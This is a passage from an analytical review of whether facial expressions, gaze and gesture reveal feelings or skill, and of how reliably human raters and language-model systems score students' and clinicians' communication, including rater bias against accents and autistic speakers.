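*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, along with the viewers' reports of what they felt. Facial movement predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of what people reported, "despite massive individual differences". This is probably the best evidence that faces carry fine-grained information about feelings. However, the participants were watching videos, while a person giving a talk also uses their face to speak and to manage an audience.

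Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same results about whether emotions reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The intensity of the emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions studied do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the same results are robust evidence that they do, because the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

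Both readings are defensible, because one is about testing a theory and the other is about diagnosing an individual. Suppose the correlation between smiling and happiness is 0.30 and both follow a bell curve. About 60% of the people in the top half for smiling will also be in the top half for happiness, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.45, the highest correlation for any of the six emotions in the data that Barrett and colleagues report, the figure is about 65%. A correlation of either size would help a psychologist show that smiles and happiness are connected, but it is too weak for a school to rely on when telling a particular student how they felt.

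Another objection in the reply is that the main analysis of happiness left out studies that followed the same person through different states. This could matter for practice tools, which might work better if they compared a student's smile today with that student's usual smile instead of with other students' smiles, because this would remove some of the differences between faces. The idea would have to be tested on people giving talks.

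The study by Manokara and colleagues gives some idea of what learners' faces might reveal on video, since its participants were young adults talking to a camera. The researchers asked for 22 positive emotions and analysed the few seconds in which each speaker thought the emotion showed most strongly. Smiling was distinctive for only eight of the 22, among them amusement and elation. Pride, hope, interest and determination went with other movements, and five emotions, including admiration, had no distinctive movement.

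Smiles appeared in 89% of the amusement clips, 21% more often than average, which implies an average of about 74% across all the emotions. Most people smiled at some point whatever pleasant thing they were describing, so a smile was poor evidence of which emotion it was. Smiles might be better at separating pleasant from unpleasant feelings, but the study did not include unpleasant ones.

The disagreement is narrower than it can sound. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict. Researchers in Ekman's tradition accept considerable variation around the standard expressions, as Scientific American reports, and Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner himself as saying that no set of movements accompanies every experience of an emotion. They differ over how large the variation is and where it comes from. Basic emotion theorists tend to attribute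 it to interference with the signal, such as social rules about what to show, while their critics think people fit their expressions to the situation. Under either explanation, a scoring system needs information about the situation or the interference before it can interpret a smile.

### What observers see

Observers' readings of a facial expression match one another better than they match what the person feels. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that people in six countries linked particular expressions with the same 12 concepts, including joy, boredom and concentration. So a system could predict fairly well that viewers will read a smile as joy, even if the person smiling feels none.

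Context changes what people see in a face. Le Mau and colleagues had one group of people rate the scenarios alone, another the actors' faces alone, and another the two together. The ratings of face and scenario together had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ratings of the scenario alone, but 0.66 with those of the face alone. The scenario therefore influenced people's judgments more than the face did, although the face still mattered. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, give the example of a child who sees a parent's alarmed face and uses the nearby spider to make sense of it. People also differ in how they combine the two kinds of information, according to *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, so even ideal observers would not all interpret a face the same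 way.

Movement over time matters as well. In *Social context shapes facial dynamics* (2026), both people and a neural network could tell what type of conversation someone was having from facial movement alone. *Spatiotemporal dynamics and substates underlie emotional signalling in facial movements* (2026) finds part of the emotional signal in the timing and stages of a movement, though its authors expect speech and natural settings to need a more complex description. Both results favour continuous video over scattered frames, since a smile that spreads slowly and one that appears suddenly can look identical in a still picture.

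People judge character partly from the emotions they perceive in a face. In *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences*, participants who labelled scowling faces as angry rated them less honest and more threatening than participants who labelled the same kind of face as disgusted. The differences were small, explaining about 1% of the variation in honesty ratings and 3% in threat ratings. Participants chose their own labels, so the study can't show that the label caused the judgement. Still, a system that shows a teacher the label "angry" beside a student's face may affect how the teacher judges the student's character as well as their mood.

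### Micro-expressions

*Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* defines a micro-expression as a facial expression that lasts less than a fifth of a second or, more loosely, less than half a second. In theory, micro-expressions occur because people cannot fully control their faces, so a feeling they are trying to hide shows briefly. A student who is privately amused by a question might smile for a few frames before looking serious again.

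Micro-expressions are rare. Burgoon cites a study that coded 700 genuine and falsified expressions and found that 2% were micro-expressions. Researchers also examined televised appeals for missing relatives, in which some of the speakers had killed the person. They found six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the genuine pleaders.

*Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* reports that micro-expressions separated liars from truth-tellers, contrary to several earlier studies it acknowledges. Even if that finding holds up, it concerns people concealing harmful plans and has little to do with a student explaining photosynthesis.

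Brief facial movements are also hard to capture. A movement that lasts a fifth of a second fills only five frames at 25 frames a second, and a language model that receives one frame per second will usually miss it. When someone is talking, software has to tell a fleeting smile from the mouth shape of an "ee" sound.

Suppose a system accurately detected a flash of fear in the middle of a talk. The student was frightened but hid it well enough that the audience probably noticed nothing, which most teachers of public speaking would call an achievement. A system that takes off points for the fear penalises the student for a feeling and gives no credit for handling it well.

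### Gaze and gesture

Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) argue in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that the meaning of gaze, posture and gesture depends on the setting, the person and what the person is trying to do, and that many people are wrong to treat these cues like words with dictionary definitions. The word "dog" means much the same thing in most sentences, but a smile with a long look means something different on a date than in a boxing ring. SapienAI's instruction that crossed arms signal defensiveness is the kind of fixed definition they object to, since a student may cross their arms because the room is cold.

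Looking away is similarly ambiguous. In the recordings by Manokara and colleagues, speakers turned their heads more often when describing interest than when describing other positive emotions, though the difference was only 6%. The researchers suggest that people may break eye contact to think. That explanation is a guess, but the finding conflicts with any rule that treats time spent looking at the camera as a measure of engagement.

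A speaker whose hands are still may be calm or nervous. Burgoon reviews experiments in which people who were lying moved and gestured less than people telling the truth, perhaps because they were controlling themselves too tightly. She adds that fear, anxiety and shame also affect how much people move. The participants were mostly adults under suspicion in staged situations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a classroom. But a nervous presenter could plausibly stiffen for the same reasons, in which case counting gestures would partly measure nervousness.

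Researchers can show that gaze or gesture reveals competence only if they have a measure of competence that doesn't come from watching the person. Darts provides one because each throw is scored. *Nonverbal pre-performance expressions of professional darts players* builds on earlier findings that observers can get valid information about how well professionals will throw from brief clips of them preparing. Non-verbal behaviour can therefore sometimes carry information about performance, but these clips show professionals moments before a narrow physical task, and a player's face may partly reflect how the match is going. Presentations have no equivalent score, and observers' ratings of a speaker's confidence can't substitute for one.

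### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a model that separates what a cue reveals from how people interpret it. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* traces the model to his work on perception, in which a person has to infer something they can't observe directly from several uncertain cues. In a diagram of the model, lines spread from the hidden quality to the cues and then converge on the judgement, like light passing through a lens.

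*The Brunswik Lens Model* uses the example of a doctor who infers an illness from symptoms. Cue validity is the correlation between a symptom and the illness. Cue use is the correlation between the symptom and the doctor's diagnosis. A laboratory test can show whether the diagnosis was right. Doctors who rely heavily on a symptom that has little to do with the illness may agree with each other and all be wrong.

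Researchers have applied the model to settings close to a learner's recording. *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?* uses it to study personality judgements from short videos that people made of themselves, with their own questionnaire answers in place of the laboratory test. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, observers generally used more cues when judging people from spoken conversation than from online chat, and the cues they used depended on the trait. Adding a picture and a voice to a transcript gives observers more cues, but the validity of each one has to be tested separately.

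For a presentation, one possible test is how much listeners learned, measured by a short quiz. The correlations below are invented.

| Cue | Correlation with what listeners learned (cue validity) | Correlation with raters' communication scores (cue use) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Looking at the camera | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Telling listeners what comes next | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A model trained on the raters' scores will weight the three cues as the raters do. If the cues are unrelated to each other, the model's correlation with their scores will be √(0.40² + 0.50² + 0.20²), or 0.67, and its correlation with what listeners learned will be (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50) / 0.67, or 0.25.

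If the developer trains the software on the quiz results instead, its correlation with learning rises to 0.51, while its correlation with the raters falls to 0.33. A school that picked the system that agreed better with human raters would therefore choose the one half as good at identifying speakers who get their message across. Real cues overlap, which complicates the arithmetic, but choosing by agreement with raters can still lead a school to the worse system.

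### Whether the audience's impression is the skill

The best defence of scoring smiles is that communication happens between people and delivery is part of it. Half of the competencies on the speech form by Morreale and colleagues concern delivery. This defence requires no claim about what the student feels, and it is also a reason to reject the quiz. An actor can make an audience cry without being sad, and if listeners warm to a speaker who smiles, the smile has worked whatever lay behind it. On this view, a test should measure the audience's impression itself, so there is no hidden quality, in the terms of the lens model, for raters to get wrong.

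Much of this is right. The judo winners' smiles were more closely associated with having an audience than with happiness, as one would expect if people smile partly for others. People also give speeches for reasons other than to inform. A eulogy would be poor if the mourners did well on a comprehension quiz but were not moved. When a rubric openly includes delivery, and the speaker can control the behaviour, listeners' responses are good evidence of skill.

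However, this argument supports less automation than its users might like. It justifies asking an audience what it thought, but not counting smiles, since the right number depends on the talk. When a student records alone, the software can only predict how certain raters would have reacted. An honest label for the score would therefore name those raters and describe the score as their likely impression of the delivery. Labelling it "confidence" would again imply that it measures the student's feelings, a claim the defence had given up.

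The defence fails where audiences respond to something the speaker isn't doing. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which defendants who looked untrustworthy received harsher sentences, and faces were more likely to look untrustworthy if their structure resembled a scowl. A student with such a face could give the same talk as a classmate, with the same words and the same smiles, and leave a worse impression. If the skill is defined as the impression, this measurement bias becomes part of the construct, and the student counts as a less skilled communicator however much they practise. The same would be true of a student with partial facial paralysis, a blind student who doesn't face the lens, or a student whose accent the raters dislike.

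To judge whether a lower score is fair, it helps to ask what the listeners lost. If a speaker turns away from the microphone, listeners miss words, and a lower score is fair. If the speaker's face hardly moves but the audience understands, remembers and is persuaded just as well, the lower rating reflects the audience's taste. Accents are harder to judge, because some listeners may understand less of an unfamiliar accent while others would follow every word. The score then depends on who is listening, so a school has to decide which audience it has in mind and how much effort listeners should make to understand.

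A communication grade that includes these prejudices holds students responsible for how other people treat them. An employer might argue that customers have the same prejudices, so a score that includes them will predict sales better than one that doesn't. That may well be true, but the score would then be a forecast of how other people will treat the student. A school could reasonably warn students about such treatment without making it part of their grade.

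## How far human raters agree

When a teacher gives a talk a 4 and the software gives it a 3, researchers usually count the difference as the software's error, even though a second teacher might also have given the talk a 3. Developers fit scoring models to human ratings and then judge the models by how closely they match human ratings, so a fault in the ratings affects both the model and its test. Chen and colleagues used human ratings both to fit and to test their public speaking model at ETS.

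### Agreement on each part of a talk

Joe and colleagues studied the human ratings in this ETS work. Raters with and without a background in teaching and evaluating oral communication used a public speaking rubric to score videos of 17 speakers on four tasks. Reliability between the two kinds of rater was 0.63 for the overall score. It was lower for persuasion (0.41) and word choice (0.23), and higher for visual aids (0.65) and vocal expression (0.75). The study's summary also gives 0.71 as the highest figure for any dimension, so the 0.75 may be a misprint.

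It is very hard to test software against human ratings when agreement between raters is only 0.23. If raters' errors are random, a program that measured word choice perfectly would correlate with one rater's scores at only √0.23, or about 0.48. A program that had learned that rater's habits could reach a higher correlation.

Joe and colleagues describe visual aids and vocal expression as "low-inference" dimensions. A rater can hear a monotone, but has to imagine an audience to judge whether a speech would be persuasive. The ETS rubric combines posture, gesture, facial expression and eye contact into a single item, so its scores can't show which of the four is hardest for raters to judge.

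Sümer, Beyan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Presentation Competence using Multimodal Nonverbal Behavioral Cues*, used 251 videos of 160 German secondary school pupils giving three-minute science presentations to a jury of two during a national contest. Four raters trained for 36 hours, and each then scored every video on a 22-item rubric. The researchers considered agreement high if the intraclass correlation for the average of all four raters was above 0.60.

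In both rounds of the contest, raters agreed well enough on gesture, eye contact, facial expression, and the melody, tempo and volume of the voice. They agreed too little in both rounds on posture, appropriate sentence structure, the use of technical terms and the layout of visual aids. They agreed too little on articulation, fluency and pauses in the earlier round only. Non-verbal behaviour is therefore not generally the area where raters agree least, but their agreement on posture is weak, and some scoring systems rely on posture.

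The low agreement on posture may partly reflect the sample, because intraclass correlation drops when the speakers are alike. A jury had already selected these pupils, and most may have stood up straight.

Some measures of agreement can be high even when raters don't distinguish one speaker from another. Willoughby, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *PSCR+ interrater agreement testing scores*, took the rubric that ETS used and expanded its single non-verbal item into ten. They called the result reliable based on speeches by four students, scored by four raters, three of whom were also dataset authors. Their main index compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce, so raters who gave every speech a 3 would get a perfect value.

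Researchers can get much better agreement by asking raters to record specific behaviour. In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, which used videos of medical students interviewing simulated patients (people trained to play a patient), coders who had practised together reached a kappa of 0.87 on non-verbal behaviour, though that estimate came from ten videos. But raters can agree more easily on what a student did than on how well it worked. *Beyond words*, a study of student group work over video calls, treats propping up one's head as a possible sign of boredom, but coders could agree on when students did this and still be wrong about who was bored.

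Broad judgements can also be reliable when specialists make them. In *CARE Model Assessment for school-age children who stutter* (2026), two clinicians rated 27 children's communication competence, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 for presentations and 0.81 for conversations. Their ratings were not significantly related to how severely the children stuttered, which suggests that they could judge communication separately from fluency. Ordinary teachers may be less reliable. Hunter and Randhawa (2001), in *The Large-Scale, Authentic Assessment of Listening and Speaking as Interactive Communication*, concluded that teachers' ratings in Saskatchewan were not yet reliable enough for high-stakes testing.

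### Speaker, rater and task

A single agreement figure doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. One rater may be harsher than the others with every student, only about slides, or only with one particular student. Generalizability theory is a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among these sources.

In *Examining Rater Reliability When Using an Analytical Rubric for Oral Presentation Assessments*, Limgomolvilas and Sukserm (2025) studied ratings of video presentations that 28 Thai engineering students gave in English. Two experienced instructors on the course scored content, delivery and visuals from 1 to 10.

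| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Some students did better overall | 37.5% |
| Students had different strengths across the three criteria | 18.1% |
| One rater was harsher overall | 0.2% |
| A rater was harsher on a particular criterion | 2.1% |
| A rater favoured particular students | 5.7% |
| Some criteria got higher scores than others | 3.9% |
| All three in combination, and unexplained error | 32.5% |

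Applying the usual formulas to the study's sums of squares changes the shares by less than six percentage points each.

The figure for overall harshness is only 0.2% partly because differences between the two instructors cancelled out. One averaged 7.66 for content and 6.92 for delivery, while the other averaged 7.23 and 7.44. A student with strong delivery and thin content would have fared better with the second instructor. In their written comments, one regularly praised or criticised how students opened their talks, while the other tended to comment only when a student fell short. Both had trouble with the recordings because many students sat down to record, which left little body language to judge, and some seemed to be reading from a script.

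Limgomolvilas and Sukserm conclude that one rater is probably enough, because their projection gives a single rater a reliability of 0.87. That projection counts only a rater's favouring of particular students as error and leaves out the 32.5%. Including it lowers the reliability to about 0.7. Their separate intraclass correlation for one rater is lower, at 0.575, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.78. The instructors also talked to each other whenever their scores differed by more than three points, which may have raised the agreement.

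Each student gave only one presentation, so the 37.5% mixes general skill with how well the topic suited the student and whether the student was having a good day. Separating these takes several tasks. In *A Preliminary Investigation of the Factors Related to the Design and Scoring* (Roohr, Burkander and Mao, 2018), a study of oral communication tasks, eight college students each recorded four webcam speeches, two informative and two persuasive, lasting two or four minutes. With two raters, satisfactory reliability required at least two tasks per student. Eight students are too few to establish how many tasks are needed, but the reason for using more than one is sound.

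Suppose differences in skill contribute 1 unit of variance, how well the topic suits the student contributes 0.5, and one rater's error contributes another 0.5. One talk scored by one rater then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.50. Having ten raters score that talk raises reliability only to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.05), or 0.65, because they all judge the student on the same topic. Two talks on different topics, each scored by a different rater, give 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.67. On these numbers, a school would gain more reliability by adding a second talk with its own rater than by adding nine raters to the first talk.

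Ratings can depend even less on the speaker when they come from the people in the conversation. *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021) analysed questionnaires from 32 German family doctors and 252 of their patients. General differences between doctors accounted for 1% of the variation in ratings. Each patient had attended a different consultation and the doctors rated themselves, so a panel watching the same video should agree far more. Still, patients of the same doctor hardly agreed more than patients of different doctors, which should make a school cautious about treating one audience's reaction as a measure of a speaker's general skill.

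### Averaging several raters

Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because one rater's accidental harshness tends to offset another's accidental generosity. If raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the differences between speakers unchanged. The reliability of the average is then given by the Spearman-Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater.

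For the Thai study, with r = 0.575 and two raters, the formula gives 1.15/1.575, or 0.73, which matches the figure the researchers report for the average. The next table shows how averaging raters' scores would change reliability, taking the ETS figures as the reliability of a single rater. A reliability of 0.80 is a common minimum for decisions that matter.

| Dimension in the ETS study | One rater | Two | Four | Eight | Raters needed for 0.80 |
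|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 14 |
| Persuasion | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 6 |
| Overall score | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Vocal expression | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

Few schools could find 14 people to judge the word choice in a two-minute talk.

The formula can also estimate one rater's reliability from the reliability of a group. In the German contest, an item that just reached 0.60 with four raters would have a reliability of 0.6/(4 − 3 × 0.6), or 0.27, with one. That is low for people with 36 hours of training, although the jury's selection of similar pupils probably contributed. If a school has a single teacher mark each talk, its reliability will be much closer to 0.27 than to 0.60.

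Research studies often rely on a single rater. In *A novel multi-measure approach to study medical students' communication performance*, one expert rated every video and another rated 15% of them, six in all, to check reliability. Six videos give a very imprecise estimate of how much the scores would have differed with another expert.

### Ten-second slices and transcripts

Extra raters are expensive, so ETS also looked for a way to speed up each rating. In *A Proof-of-Concept Study on Scoring Oral Presentation Videos in Higher Education*, Feng, Joe and colleagues (2019) had four novice raters score ten presentations in parts. The raters watched short slices of the video to score vocal expression and non-verbal behaviour, and read a transcript to score organisation and word choice.

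Ratings of four ten-second slices had reliability "somewhat similar" to that of ratings of the full video, and more slices added little. This result is promising but tentative, because it is based on only ten talks. The raters who read transcripts were also consistent with one another, but their scores correlated poorly with the reference scores. The researchers thought this was probably because of the difference between text and video.

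The transcript result matters for language-model judges, which usually read only the words. Consistent scores from a transcript may measure something other than the talk an audience saw. That doesn't make them worse, since viewers may give a fluent, smiling speaker more credit for organisation than the speech deserves, a mistake readers can't make.

### Errors that raters share

A halo effect is an error in which an impression formed in one area influences judgements in another. It can make a rubric look more informative than it is. If a rater likes a speaker and marks up all eight items on a rubric, the scores agree but contain little more than one opinion. When several raters like the same kind of speaker, they also agree with each other.

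The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for bias that raters share, because it assumes their errors are independent. Suppose accent is unrelated to skill, and that skill contributes 1 unit of variance to each rater's scores, a reaction to accent that every rater shares contributes 0.5, and the rater's individual error contributes 1. Two raters will correlate at 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. Averaging ten raters cuts the individual error to 0.1 and raises the apparent reliability to 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. But skill accounts for only 1/1.6 of the variance in the averaged scores, or 62.5%, and even a thousand raters wouldn't raise that above 67%.

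Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, looked for a shared reaction of this kind. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ doing a mock audition for a reality show. They presented the first ten seconds after each greeting in five forms: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still picture and a transcript. Each of the 214 student raters received only one form, and nobody told them that the study concerned autism.

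The students rated the autistic adults less favourably in every format except the transcript. The gap was widest for awkwardness, at almost three standard deviations, and was not significant for intelligence or trustworthiness. Even a still picture led to a less favourable overall rating. With only 20 people in each group, a small gap in the transcript ratings could have gone undetected, but the large gap in the other formats clearly came from how people looked and sounded.

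A second experiment, in which 37 students rated still frames from conversations, shows how one impression can affect several ratings. In separate blocks, the students rated how awkward and how approachable each person seemed, and whether they could see themselves being friends with that person. The average ratings of the autistic adults on any two of these questions correlated above 0.95, so the three questions gave nearly the same information. Seeing ten pictures of the same person did not change the ratings.

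The raters gave first impressions of how likeable the adults seemed, and a trained teacher with a rubric might do better. The adults also chose their own words, so the groups may have differed in what they said as well as how they said it. But a webcam task is much like the mock audition, since both involve a short solo address to a camera. Raters may agree that an autistic student communicates badly mainly because the student seems awkward to them.

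### The same words from different speakers

The cleanest way to find prejudice is to have different speakers say the same words. In Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2021), *Accent bias and perceptions of professional competence in England*, 848 people judged mock interview answers for a trainee post at a corporate law firm. Members of the public gave lower ratings to working-class and ethnic London accents, especially if the raters were older, lived in southern England or came from a higher social class, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Accent bias exists but people can resist the urge to discriminate*.

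Lawyers did better in the same project, which had 25 legal professionals check the quality of ten written answers and then recorded each answer in five accents. Accent Bias Britain's *Attitudes at work* describes how 61 other lawyers and recruiters listened to ten answers each, never hearing the same speaker or question twice. Queen Mary University of London reports that their ratings followed the quality of the answers whatever the accent, and matched the ratings of professionals who had only read them. The recordings were audio only, and the raters were experts judging content they knew well, whereas teachers marking "confidence" would have less to base their ratings on.

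Results on race are mixed. In Yeates, Woolf and colleagues (2017), *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, British doctors who examine medical students scored near-identical videos of white and British Asian actors in a simulated clinical exam. The doctors recognised words linked to Asian stereotypes faster than neutral words (716 milliseconds against 769), so the stereotypes were active. But the students' ethnicity did not influence their scores or written feedback. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.35 on a seven-point scale. *Is it them or is it us*, a commentary on the trial, points out that without a control group, the trial cannot show whether watching the videos activated the stereotypes or whether they were already active.

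Brown, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, tested 163 simulated patients, rather than doctors, as raters. Each watched six scripted videos and gave up to eight marks for communication and professionalism. At the fail level, the Black candidate got a median of one mark less than the white candidate. At the borderline level, the Black candidate got two marks more than the white candidate in the results table (one in the discussion), and the Chinese candidate got one more. Marks for clear passes did not differ significantly.

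The researchers suggest that raters who were unsure about a borderline performance gave non-white candidates the benefit of the doubt. This is plausible, but each non-white group had only one actor, so the raters may have been reacting to that man's manner. The Chinese actor also had a mild accent. If the pattern is real, averaging scores across all the videos would make it easy to miss, because the lower scores would offset the higher ones. Errors on borderline performances would also matter most in an exam, since one or two marks there can decide who passes.

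None of these experiments varied the speaker's sex while keeping the words fixed.

Ordinary exam records are a poor substitute for such experiments. Yeates and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 3 of 1,790 examiners showed ethnic bias compared with other examiners who had watched the same candidates. That is good evidence that few examiners were unusually biased, but the comparison can't detect a bias that examiners share, such as when both mark down the same accent. Another study they cite is better evidence against examiner bias because it found similar ethnic gaps on machine-marked written papers, where no examiner sees or hears the student.

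### Training and mixed panels

Training is the usual remedy for disagreement between raters, but its measured effects are smaller than the time spent on it might suggest. *Repetition of anchor stimuli and nature of vocal samples* compared two groups of speech-therapy students who judged recordings of disordered voices. Only one group heard reference voices repeatedly. Average kappa between students was 0.28 with the repetition and 0.25 without it. The students were also inconsistent in their own judgements, which limits how closely they can agree with each other. When they judged some recordings a second time, their agreement with themselves averaged 0.43 with the repetition and 0.36 without it.

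Other studies, including the one with the German raters, report agreement after training but have no untrained group for comparison. In *A new group-based online job interview training program using computer graphics robots*, two raters trained for about ten hours before scoring videos of autistic adults' mock interviews and reached only moderate reliability. Training may have improved agreement in both studies, but neither shows by how much.

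Training aimed at a particular prejudice has better support. Accent Bias Britain's *Reducing bias through training* describes tests of several ways to make recruiters aware of accent bias, and reports that such training can reduce accent-based differences in ratings of professional competence. Sasson and Morrison (2017), in *First Impressions of Adults with Autism Improve with Diagnostic Disclosure*, found that observers formed better impressions of autistic adults when they knew the diagnosis, and when they knew more about autism. A school could teach raters about autism without asking any student to disclose a diagnosis.

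None of the experiments described here compared a mixed panel of raters with a uniform one, so the case for diverse panels is still mostly arithmetic. If all ten raters take a point off for an accent, the average falls by a point, and if only five do, it falls by half a point. The English accent results suggest the choice of raters would matter, since age, region and class all affected the ratings. Matching raters to students by race may not help much, though. Brown and colleagues cite studies in which students gained nothing from having a simulated patient of their own race.

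A mixed panel would probably also agree less, because half its members would dispute the lost point. That disagreement is useful because it shows that the score depends on who is judging. But a developer who wants clean training data may drop the raters who differ most from the rest. If most of the panel dislikes an accent, this removes the raters who don't, and the model learns the prejudice from ratings that agree closely.

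## How closely machines match human ratings of communication

Several systems now produce scores that match human ratings about as closely as the raters match each other. Most of these systems use only a transcript. Agreement between machine and human scores is very high for simple spoken behaviours, moderate for broader skills, and poor in the one direct test of non-verbal communication described here.

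Keeping test speakers out of training matters less for most language-model judges, because they aren't fitted to any speaker's recordings. But a researcher who tries ten models or prompts and reports the best one has still used the test recordings to choose it, so the result will look a little too good.

### Interviews before language models

The early interview studies, such as the one with MIT students, fitted models to measured features of words, voice and face. In *Automatic assessment of communication skill in non-conventional interview settings* (2017), two experts rated 100 structured interviews, and a model sorted the interviewees into better and worse communicators with 75% accuracy. The model did equally well on video and written interviews, so analysing face and voice brought no visible gain. The comparison is loose, because the experts used a different rubric for each format.

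*Prediction of Communication Effectiveness During Media Skills Training* (2021) studied 33 students and staff at a London university who gave practice television interviews. Commercial software and wearable sensors measured their faces, voices and movements during the first 30 seconds, but the analysis did not include their words. The human raters were told to concentrate on non-verbal cues, and their intraclass correlation was 0.78. The best of five statistical models put 78% of people on the correct side of the midpoint. Each prediction was for a person whose data had not been used to fit the model.

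Always answering "poor communicator" would have been right for 55% of the 33 people. With so few people, the 95% interval around the 78% accuracy runs from about 62% to 89%. Before testing the models, the researchers selected the features that correlated with the ratings, apparently using all 33 people, which would inflate the accuracy. The study suggests that non-verbal behaviour can predict non-verbal impressions, but it is too small to show how well.

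### Language models reading transcripts

Machines agree with human raters most when the task is to spot a specific thing that somebody said. In *Automated Scoring of Communication Skills in Physician-Patient Interaction* (Rezayi, Ha and colleagues, 2025), third- and fourth-year American medical students watched a short video of a patient and replied aloud for up to a minute. Software searched the transcribed replies for 26 behaviours, such as praising a patient's efforts to lose weight. Its F1 score (also called the F-measure) averaged 0.94 across eight cases.

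Marking every behaviour as present would have given an F1 of 0.72, because about 60% of the expected behaviours did occur. If the software's misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 of 0.94 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.85, which is still very good. The researchers tested the software on cases it had not seen, but students who replied to several cases could have appeared in both the training and test data.

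Rezayi and colleagues do not report agreement between human annotators, but they had three people re-examine 35 instances in which the software had apparently missed one of the harder behaviours. A majority of the reviewers agreed with the software on 17 of them. Some of the apparent misses were therefore probably errors in the original human annotations, even though senior staff had checked those annotations.

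Rating how well somebody communicated is harder. Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, gave four language models the transcripts of ten interviews between health students and simulated patients. Experts had agreed on 174 scores, each from 1 to 5, but there is no figure for how closely their ratings matched before they reached agreement. The models matched the experts' exact score about half the time at best. Depending on the model and prompt, they came within one point 67% to 91% of the time. This second measure is lenient, because a program that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

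*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on overall ratings. The study used recordings from an earlier trial in which participants talked with simulated patients about serious illness. The simulated patients scored their own conversations, and four other professionals scored the videos. The language model read only the transcripts, yet its overall scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the human scores. The scores from each human source correlated with the average of the others at between 0.63 and 0.83.

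The researchers used the same recordings to choose this model from ten set-ups. All ten correlated with the human average at between 0.64 and 0.77, so the choice can't explain most of the match. The large differences between skills, which the overall figure doesn't show, are a bigger concern. The correlation was 0.80 for empowering the patient, 0.67 for empathy and 0.43 for being explicit.

Hasan and colleagues then used the model to score 59 other clinicians and students, who talked to AI patients in scenarios chosen from a set of 24. No human scored those conversations. The earlier trial had covered only one scenario, so the correlation of 0.76 may not hold for others, such as a dentist talking to a parent.

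*The Art of Audience Engagement* (Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of research talks, with both working from text. The speakers were graduate students and faculty members who spoke to a virtual-reality audience. Sixty people, in two groups, rated 24 of the talks after reading the first fifth of each transcript. Their average ratings correlated at 0.69 with the models' ratings. Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be anywhere from modest to very strong.

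The human ratings had intraclass correlations of 0.92 and 0.86 in the two groups. Schmälzle and colleagues label these as figures for a single rater but take them as evidence that the group averages are reliable. If the figures describe averages, and each group had 30 raters, the reliability of one rater would be only 0.28 and 0.17 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

The correlation is limited evidence of how well the models would score a whole talk. Their ratings of the first fifth of a speech correlated at only 0.64, on average, with their ratings of the full transcript, so agreement with people on the opening does not guarantee agreement on the rest. The researchers also corrected the transcripts by hand, including errors caused by foreign accents and mumbling, which a school that scores hundreds of students automatically won't do.

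Collaboration is difficult for both people and software to score. In Google's test, described by Globerson and colleagues, 188 adults produced 373 usable conversations with AI teammates. Two experts scored the same subset, roughly a quarter of the conversations. Their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, both on whether a conversation contained enough evidence to score and on what score it deserved. The model's agreement with the experts was similar.

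Globerson and colleagues fitted a formula that turned the model's ratings of individual turns into a score for the whole conversation. They tested it on conversations left out of the fitting. Most people had produced two conversations, though, and they do not report whether both of a person's conversations were left out together. This probably matters less than it would for a system trained on faces or voices, which could learn to recognise a person.

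*CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that uses a language model to score group discussions from transcripts. Two or three experts rated each of ten discussions from a collection that ranged from children's workshops to college classes. The experts' agreement was 0.637 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding the language model as another rater changed it to 0.639.

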